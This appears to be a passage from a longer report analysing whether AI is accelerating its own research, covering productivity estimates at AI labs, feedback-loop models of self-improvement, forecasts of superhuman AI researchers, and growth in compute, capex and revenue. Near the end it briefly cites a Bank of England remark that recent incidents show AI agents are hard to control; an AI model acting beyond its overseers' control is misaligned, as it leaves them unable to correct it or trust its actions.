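Counting code avoids self-deception. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain because the count ignores quality.

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to the eightfold increase, assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025. Every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

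An example shows why the inference is plausible and where it could fail. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and every project needs a fixed amount of each. If coding becomes eight times faster, a project takes a little over half as long as before, so researchers finish 1.8 times as many projects and write only 1.8 times as much code. For the amount of code to rise eightfold, they must have found ways to use much more code per project, perhaps by building better tools or testing more ideas. Under the simplest model that allows this, Cobb–Douglas, their research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

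The weak point is the assumption that the new code is as useful as the old. Agents tend to write more code than necessary, and code that takes almost no effort to produce is often worth less. If half of the new code is padding, the useful increase is fourfold and the same formula gives 2. If researchers also originally spent only a third of their time on code, it gives 1.6. The eightfold increase in code therefore supports a real gain for each researcher, but "more than double" is at the optimistic end of the plausible range.

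A gain for each researcher isn't the same as a gain for the company. Cotra works backwards from METR's finding to ask how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled. The calculation has two steps:

1. Overall progress, measured as effective compute, comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. AI speeds up only the algorithms, so they have to improve by more than a factor of 2 to double the total. If each source used to contribute half, algorithms must now improve three times as fast.
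2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute hasn't grown any faster, the Cobb–Douglas formula requires the labour to rise by the square of the gain, which is nine times.

The table repeats this for other estimates of how much AI has sped up progress overall.

| Overall pace due to AI | Pace of better algorithms | Gain in research labour |
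|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |

Cotra gets a range of four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty in the first step. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore puts the gain today at perhaps ten times, and notes that this agrees well with the twelvefold gain that staff report. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams lose much of their time to coordination.

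The agreement between ten and twelve is less impressive than it looks, because squaring magnifies every error. If AI has sped up progress by 1.4 times instead of 2, the required gain falls from nine times to about three. A threefold gain would fit Kwa's analysis of the code just as well, and would mean that staff overestimate their own gain by a factor of four. People in METR's 2025 trial overestimated theirs by a factor of only about 1.5. They thought they were about 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they were about 0.84 times as fast.

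## Will the speed-up feed on itself?

AI can double the pace of AI research without starting a runaway process, in which AI progress would keep getting faster even if the laboratories stopped adding people and chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this a self-sustaining acceleration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They calculate that AI does not yet speed up AI research enough to cause it, though the effect seems to be strengthening. The calculation depends heavily on how much progress extra research effort produces, which nobody has measured well.

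### Where the loop could weaken

The loop has four steps, and each could weaken it:

1. Better models do more research work. If they can do only some kinds of it, people become the bottleneck for the rest.
2. More research work produces better algorithms. But ideas need testing, so a laboratory may run short of chips for experiments, and good ideas get harder to find.
3. Better algorithms raise effective compute. Some of them help only in very large training runs, so they pay off only if the company also gets more chips.
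4. More effective compute produces better models. Good data may run short, or the models may improve mainly at work that is easy to check.

Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop, so one weak link can prevent a runaway. Even full automation of research doesn't guarantee a runaway, because progress could still slow if each improvement makes the next one much harder. For the same reason, a machine able to design better machines would not "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion, as the mathematician I. J. Good claimed in 1965.

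### How much labour does a doubled pace require?

A simple formula for the second step is

pace of algorithmic progress = *L*<sup>a</sup> × *E*<sup>1−a</sup>

where *L* is research labour, *E* is compute for experiments and *a* is how much labour counts. Both inputs are 1 when they are on their old trend. For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, which Cotra thinks a doubling of overall progress requires, labour has to rise four- to ninefold if *a* is one half.

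Those figures change a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Labour needed for twice the pace | Labour needed for three times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Labour counts for two-thirds | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |
| Labour and compute count equally | 4 times | 9 times |
| Labour counts for one-third | 8 times | 27 times |
| Equal weights, experiment compute doubled | 2 times | 4.5 times |
| Equal weights, poor substitutes | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

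The last row uses a different formula, 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*E*), which assumes that labour and compute can't easily replace each other. Nine times the labour then makes progress only 1.8 times as fast. Even unlimited labour could not quite double the pace, because researchers would spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

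Extra experiment compute may explain part of Anthropic's speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, twice the usual experiment compute would raise overall progress to 1.24 times its old pace with no extra help from AI. This weakens the case that AI labour caused most of the speed-up. AI may still have contributed indirectly, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

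Tadepalli also checks the labour figures by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Greenblatt's model implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its frontier models. That is hard to believe. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's compute to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates from these answers that the switch to frontier AI makes each researcher about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

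However, GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and was already useful, so the OpenAI question leaves out whatever researchers gained from AI before then. The answers also come from a different company. They are still a good reason to doubt a tenfold gain, because people probably find it easier to judge what they would trade for a tool than to estimate how many times more productive it makes them.

### Why a fixed boost fades

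Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort. AI companies have followed the same pattern. Their staff grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold.

Suppose research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, and AI then permanently triples the productivity of all research in a single step. Algorithms improve three times as fast at first. But researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so the pace falls to 1.6 times the old one after six months and 1.3 times after a year. Eventually the company returns to its old pace, a year ahead of its old schedule.

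Anthropic's faster trend has lasted about a year. If AI is the main cause, its help must have kept growing, as Cotra argues. That fits the loop, but AI's help could also have grown because Anthropic used more chips and people to train better models. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep going without additional chips or people.

### The condition for a runaway

In the extreme case, AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets those chips do roughly twice as much research. Whether progress speeds up then depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long as the one before.

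| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

Even with AI doing all the work, progress slows down if *r* is below 1 and keeps accelerating if it is above 1. With an *r* of 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months, so some physical limit would have to end the process first. For instance, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

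Forethought, a research group, compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort and found that efficiency was probably growing faster, which would put *r* above 1. The estimates vary widely, though. Cunningham and colleagues collected figures for efficiency growth from several studies, and dividing the logarithm of each by the logarithm of the growth in research inputs gives *r*:

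| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | *r* if inputs double every year | *r* if inputs triple every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, frontier models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all of training) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all of training) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

More of these values are above 1 than below it, but companies have published little about their training compute since 2024, so it is uncertain even whether the true value is above 1. Past progress may also be a poor guide to progress with a fixed number of chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms improved faster for large models than for small ones. If many improvements help only at a larger scale, progress would slow once companies stopped building larger models, no matter how much research AI did. But researchers may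 have concentrated on such improvements because they expected more chips, and with a fixed supply they might look for other kinds.

### How strong is the loop now?

People still do much of the research, so the loop's present strength also depends on how much each improvement in the models adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

- *r*, which they set at 1
- the gain in research effort for each extra ECI point
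- the number of ECI points gained as algorithms improve, which they infer from the effect of more compute (tripling it adds about 7 points)

The product exceeds 1 if each ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain around the release of Mythos Preview. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, that gain comes to about 9% a point, short of the 15% needed.

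Even 9% is probably too high. Staff may overestimate their gains, and labour is only one part of research effort. The survey was also about Mythos Preview, which was probably stronger than Opus 4.8, so the gain should be spread over more ECI points. The gains in more recent reports don't cross the threshold either. By October, Anthropic staff reported a twelvefold gain in informal Slack polls answered with emoji. If Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 roughly represent the models behind the two reports, productivity tripled over 11.5 points, or about 10% a point.

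The 15% threshold is very uncertain. If *r* is 2.1, the highest value in the right-hand column above, each point has to add only about 7%, and the loop may already be self-sustaining. If *r* is 0.4, each point would have to add nearly 40%. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

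Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a gap that large if AI made researchers only 1.3 to 1.5 times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times. Naam wrote in September, before METR's report on Anthropic, which suggests a larger productivity gain. Even so, Naam may be right that the loop does not yet sustain itself.

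A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. If each round of extra progress produces 60% as much in the next round, the loop has a strength of 0.6, and the total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ..., or 2.5 times the original amount. As long as companies keep adding people and chips at a steady rate, progress would settle at twice the old pace with a strength of 0.5 and ten times with a strength of 0.9. So AI could have doubled Anthropic's pace without the loop coming close to sustaining itself. The danger is that the closer the strength gets to 1, the more each small increase speeds up progress.

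### Cotra's year to superintelligence

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For example, suppose a company now makes progress at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again each time it completes what used to be a year's worth of progress. The first year's worth takes six months, the next takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and so on. However many of these steps follow, they take less than twelve months in total.

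The crucial assumption is how quickly the pace doubles. In the twelve months to October 2025, Anthropic made roughly as much progress as would have taken two years at its earlier pace. If its pace doubles each time it makes that much progress, the same series of doublings takes up to 24 months instead of 12. METR's index scores are too noisy to show whether the pace has kept rising since then.

The extrapolation also assumes that *r* stays high. AI may be improving some parts of training much faster than others, which would cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute by 90% would make training about 1.8 times as efficient, and cutting it to zero would only double the efficiency. Progress could look explosive for a while and then stall until AI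 could improve the other process.

### The forecasting models

The AI Futures Project has built the most detailed public model of the loop. In its simulations, AI automates coding first and then "research taste" (judging which ideas and experiments are worth trying), after which AI progress can accelerate sharply. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that coding automation would arrive three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because it projected a smaller speed-up in research from AI before coding was fully automated.

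In the August 2026 version, the growth rate of coding uplift was a key input. Uplift in Anthropic's surveys had risen from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the gain above 1 had doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, used five months, which still allows more than two doublings a year.

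After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November. In those futures, the median date for reaching a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. A company reaches this milestone when it would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The dates were later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, which ruled out many of the fastest futures.

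Simpler methods gave somewhat later answers:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |

Most of these forecasts agree on 2027, but they aren't independent. The main model and several of the others rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so an error in those would move many of the dates together. The February median is also weak because the model had given very little chance to such a large speed-up by November, so the median relies on the small share of the model's outcomes that fit the latest data. The group says its analysis of why the model was wrong is highly preliminary.

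METR's *Notes* describe a simpler version of the AI Futures model, with only eight parameters, that Thomas Kwa published in February 2026. It predicts a later date, about 2032, for when AI will do 99% of AI research and development. Kwa's model predates the reports of rapidly growing uplift at Anthropic, so the five-year gap reflects newer evidence as well as different assumptions.

### Will experiments have to wait for chips?

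Experiments already use most research compute. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Agents also need chips, and OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips that are running agents can't run experiments, so adding AI agents as researchers can make the compute shortage worse.

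The flat number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI fits this bottleneck, though better-chosen experiments could still speed up progress. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration at Anthropic in the next year, but outsiders can't see its reasons. Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models caught up in public tests in the autumn even though it had probably been using weaker internal models to help with research. That counts against the idea that the lab with the best AI assistant will lead. It doesn't show that AI assistance has little effect, because Google may have made up for its weaker models with more chips or better ideas.

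Companies could help settle the matter with little effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both would help far more than doubling either one alone, labour and compute are poor substitutes, and the lowest row of the labour table is closest to the truth. How fast companies can add chips and pay for them separately limits the loop.

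### Can AI learn research judgement?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI can automate its own research without first learning to ask profound questions. AI recently solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 88 hours, even though, as Toby Ord points out, there is little evidence that it can find important new fields. Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while laboratories mostly want a method that works. Persistently trying many combinations of known ideas may be enough to find one.

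The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, provides some support. Between May 2024 and March 2026, programmers cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold improvement. METR examined all 77 records and found that shallow and moderately deep ideas, such as changing settings or adapting known techniques, produced about 21-fold of it. Patel expects AI to do this kind of work well, but only four of the records came from AI agents. METR later compared what agents and people spend to achieve the same improvement, and The Decoder reported that the early results for agents were also underwhelming, though the newest models could change that.

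Patel's comparison with mathematics leaves out the time and compute needed to check an idea. A computer can verify a formal proof quickly, but a laboratory may have to train a large model to learn whether a new pretraining method works. Cunningham and Manish Shetty stress this difference in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026). They expect agents to do well where each attempt takes little compute, such as finding better prompts or better software for running a model, and less well in pretraining, where results take longer and people may have to think harder about what to try.

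Anthropic's data suggest that AI's research judgement is improving. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time. By August, Claude "led" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. These figures are evidence that AI can do more than carry out orders, but they don't show that it can choose a research direction for months without help. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

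Even an AI that excels at AI research might not lead to superintelligence. Tadepalli notes that people who expect long delays often accept that AI will automate AI research but think progress in other fields will have to wait for new data. METR's report covers only well-specified tasks, so it has no evidence on this. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to easily checked work, such as programming and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a general one.

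### What forecasters expect

Forecasts have moved earlier. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records in general forecasting, considered whether AI progress would become more than three times as fast by 2029, and both groups thought it unlikely. More recent forecasters mostly take rapid automation more seriously, but their dates for full automation still differ by more than a decade. The last two rows come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate that Patel hosted.

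| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and experts | August 2025 | 8% and 20% chance that effective compute will be growing three times as fast by 2029 |
| Thomas Kwa | February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research in about 2032 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of AI that could build its own successor |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that beats top experts at nearly everything |
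| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | More than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | About 20% chance of the same; full automation most likely around 2040 |

These forecasts concern different events, and some assume that nobody deliberately slows development. A single date can also mislead, because Erdil gives a median of 2040 but still sees a one-in-five chance of AI that surpasses every human expert within about two years. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely and that either one was high enough to call for a plan.

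## Can the growth in computing power and money continue?

AI companies have sustained research by buying more chips every year, so progress depends partly on how long they can keep doing so. Computing power is still growing very fast, but by most measures its growth rate has held steady or fallen since 2023. A surge in the world's chip supply therefore doesn't explain why models might have improved faster in 2026. The leading companies also can't keep growing at their present rate for many more years unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

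### How fast is each input growing?

Most of the rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. The rates for single sites come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Capital spending, or capex, is what a company spends on lasting assets such as buildings and chips.

| Input | Growth per year | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier models | 5 times since 2020 | Steady |
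| Compute of all AI chips sold each quarter | 6 times in 2023, 2.5 times since 2024 | Slower than in 2023 |
| Compute at the largest data centre | 3.3 times since August 2024 | Steady |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3 times since mid-2024 | Steady |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times since 2023 | Uneven, with a leap for each new kind of chip |
| Capex of five large cloud companies | 1.7 times since 2023 | Steady, perhaps rising lately |

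Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing as the year before. Multiplying the two gives the fivefold growth in the first row, so most of that growth comes from higher spending. Epoch has little data on the leading companies' own training runs since early 2025, so it could have missed a recent change.

Chip sales grew fastest in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the success of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect only a lull before Nvidia's next chips. Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's chips, measured by computing power, between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

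The slowdown began earlier than an older estimate makes it appear. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives Epoch's figure from January, which covers growth since 2022, including the rush of 2023. A newer estimate has chip sales doubling every nine months.

The leading laboratories' computing power has grown faster than the industry's because they have taken a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, about fourfold growth a year. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025.

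One company's growth can still jump while the totals rise steadily. Anthropic was reportedly about to double its compute spending from $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, and it rented a whole data centre from its rival xAI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd suggested last spring that Mythos was ahead of trend because of an unusually large increase in training compute, since it cost about five times as much to use as earlier models. METR later ruled this out as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, so the extra chips may have gone to customers or experiments.

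### What could slow it down?

Companies have increased training compute partly by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year, and that runs longer than about nine months probably don't make economic sense, because a company that started later could use better chips and methods and finish first. On current trends, runs will reach nine months around 2027, though it could happen anytime from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies added chips faster.

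The laboratories also cannot keep increasing their share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

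If total compute is to quadruple every year while computing power per dollar rises 1.5-fold, the industry has to increase its spending about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and more than $7 trillion in 2029, or about 6% of today's world economy. Epoch's Josh You concludes that this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

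For now, spending on AI is still growing. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and all the guidance so far points to higher spending in 2027. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget.

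However, the cloud companies can no longer pay for this growth out of their earnings alone. Epoch AI compared five of them, the same four plus Oracle, and found that capex was growing by 70% a year and cash from operations by 23%. On those trends, capex would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch expected Alphabet, Google's parent, to reach that point early in 2027 and Meta later that year, but Fitzgerald reports that both already spent more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. A fine and a large bill for chip inventory contributed to Alphabet's shortfall.

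The companies remain profitable and can borrow or sell shares, so they don't have to stop building. A case study by Epoch's Campbell Hutcheson in August found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's growth. Construction may delay companies sooner. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and Microsoft cut its expected 2026 spending by $5 billion because suppliers were delivering capacity late. An Epoch report commissioned by Google DeepMind found that the industry could probably overcome obstacles in compute, power and data until 2030 (Epoch AI, 2026).

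### Was reinforcement learning a temporary boost?

A company can increase one kind of training much faster than its total compute if that kind starts with a very small share of the total. Suppose total training compute grows fivefold a year, and the company raises RL's share from 1% to 50% over two years.

| Year | Total training compute | Share for RL | RL compute | Growth in RL compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
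| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1 | |
| 1 | 500 | 10% | 50 | 50 times |
| 2 | 2,500 | 50% | 1,250 | 25 times |
| 3 | 12,500 | 50% | 6,250 | 5 times |

In year 3 the company still spends five times as much on RL as the year before, but it no longer gets extra growth from raising RL's share. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds a similar amount of ability, RL adds less than half as much ability in year 3 as it did in year 1.

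*METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, used this argument to predict a slowdown. Time horizons were then doubling every three and a half months. The post's chart showed them returning to the earlier rate of doubling every seven months by the end of 2026, although the text said this could take until 2027. The gains from the faster period would remain after the slowdown. Two years at the faster rate would make time horizons about ten times as long as two years at the slower rate.

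The slowdown had not clearly appeared by December. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly 5 hours in November 2025, doubling every seven months would give about 18 hours by the end of 2026, while doubling every 105 days would give almost 70. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February, but METR's main chart can't show which path the strongest later models followed. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November showed no slowdown, and neither did the Epoch index.

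The prediction therefore looks wrong for 2026 but remains open for 2027. METR's 80% horizon provided some early support for it. Readers of the post pointed out that this horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3, and Todd judged Opus 4.6 to be on or slightly below trend by that measure.

RL also produced its gains more gradually than some people had expected. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt described reasonably compelling arguments that greatly scaled-up RL could have brought the 50% horizon to 8 hours by then, but it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. A method that takes longer to scale up can keep progress fast for longer, which may partly explain why the predicted slowdown is late. Alternatively, the easy gains from RL may have run out in 2026 just as OpenAI's pretraining recovered.

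### Does each success cost more and more?

Each word that a reasoning model writes while working on a problem takes compute, and Toby Ord argues that using more compute per answer has been the main source of recent gains. If so, companies are getting higher scores partly by spending more to run their models, and progress should slow once the models become too expensive to use. *METR Time Horizons* treats this as another reason the pace might return to its pre-2024 level.

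Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disagrees. ("Inference" means running a finished model.) A reader's comment on the post proposes testing this by comparing how quickly running costs and time horizons double.

A higher cost per task isn't worrying in itself, because a person also costs more for a longer job. By Todd's estimate, an agent can do an hour-long coding task for about $0.30, while a person would cost $30. If the agent's cost doubles each time the horizon doubles, it stays at 1% of the human cost however long the tasks become. If its cost triples each time, the agent becomes as expensive as the person after 11 to 12 doublings, which would take a little over three years at 105 days per doubling. So even if Ord is right that companies are paying more for each success, the trend could continue for several years.

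Better hardware and software can also hold the cost down. Epoch found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Meta told investors that it expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

But computing itself has become more expensive. Todd notes that the cost of renting chips used to fall by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% within four months in early 2026. A continued rise would make every task more expensive, but it would also show that customers think the work is worth paying for. Some users will pay far more for a run than an ordinary employer would, such as a laboratory that might improve its next model or an attacker who expects to steal millions.

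### Is revenue accelerating?

Todd's favourite "benchmark" is revenue, because a company can train a model to do well on a test more easily than it can persuade customers to pay. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing fast enough to increase eightfold in a year.

Much of that acceleration may come from adding together two companies that grow at different speeds. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company starts with 10 units of revenue and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 unit and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows about 3.6-fold in the first year and 4.8-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

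| Year | Larger company | Smaller company | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 3.6 times |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 190 | 4.8 times |
| 3 | 270 | 1,000 | 1,270 | 6.7 times |

The total grows at a faster rate every year, although neither company's growth rate rises. Its growth approaches tenfold as the smaller company comes to make up most of the total, but only if that company keeps growing at its old pace. Todd therefore wanted to see how fast Anthropic would grow after overtaking OpenAI.

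Anthropic's revenue growth accelerated at first, then slowed sharply. The table uses the company's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The figures up to July come from Epoch's newsletters, including *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The last figure comes from the company's filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

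| Period | Anthropic's run rate | Growth as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion to $9 billion | 9 times |
| January–March 2026 | $9 billion to $30 billion | More than 80 times |
| April–July 2026 | $30 billion to $65 billion | 10 times |
| August–October 2026 | $65 billion to $81 billion | 2.4 times |

Three months is a short time, and the growth is uneven. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a surge within a single month. Anthropic warned in the filing that its growth may slow sharply. A chip shortage could also be holding sales back. Todd doubted in the spring that Anthropic could keep up its pace, because there wasn't enough compute available.

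OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion in October, about $20 billion less than earlier reports had suggested, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. An error that large is a reason to be careful with all such figures. Taken at face value, the two companies' combined annualized revenue grew from $30 billion to about $131 billion in ten months, a yearly rate of 5.9-fold. That is faster than in 2025 but slower than Todd's figure for early 2026, and most of the slowdown came after the summer, when Amodei said that AI itself was speeding up. Revenue can lag behind ability, so this doesn't refute Amodei, but it doesn't support the claim that AI sped up in the autumn either.

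### Is AI a bubble, and would that make it hype?

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned on 26 November that companies were financing AI in "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" ways. Financing is circular when, for example, a cloud company invests in an AI company that spends the money on renting the cloud company's computers. Amazon and Google each have billions invested in Anthropic and also rent chips to it. If customers spend less on AI than expected, such companies can lose money both as investors and as suppliers. The Bank thinks these links make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another.

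According to Bank of England figures in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. The Bank puts their current debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. Some of these commitments don't appear on the companies' balance sheets, because separate legal entities borrow the money and the cloud companies guarantee the debt or promise to lease the buildings. The Bank expects AI businesses to need even more financing in 2027.

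According to its filing, Anthropic has signed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, more than its current revenue. Anthropic could afford this fairly easily if its revenue doubled or tripled again, but not if it stopped growing. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, sees a danger even if the profits are only delayed.

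Whether AI is a bubble and whether its abilities are overstated are separate questions, though people who call it a bubble often mean both. A bubble means that investors have paid more than future profits will justify. Suppose they spend $1 trillion on data centres expecting profits of $100 billion a year, but competition between AI companies cuts the profits to $20 billion. That would be a terrible investment even if the models did everything their makers promised. Similarly, the internet kept spreading after the shares of internet companies crashed in 2000.

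Conversely, AI companies could earn excellent profits from coding assistants even if their predictions of self-improving AI turned out to be wrong. Share prices are therefore poor evidence of how capable the models are. In one week of November, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value, although no model had become less capable. In the same summary that warns about financing, the Bank says that frontier AI capabilities have continued to grow since July and that recent incidents show how hard AI agents are to control.

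A crash would still slow progress, because the laboratories depend on outside money for their chips, but the effect would be gradual. Suppose annual spending on chips stopped growing after a year in which the world's stock of computing power had tripled. Because each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, the stock would still double in the next year and grow by about three-quarters in the year after that.

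## Is faster progress visible outside tests?

If AI is becoming more useful at a rising rate, the effects should eventually appear beyond benchmarks, loss curves and chip sales, in how much people discover and get done with it. Some effects appeared in 2026, when people and AI systems found software flaws and solved famous mathematical problems far faster than in any earlier year. But publicly known algorithms improved no faster than before, and the gains in ordinary work look modest.

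### Software flaws, mathematics and algorithms

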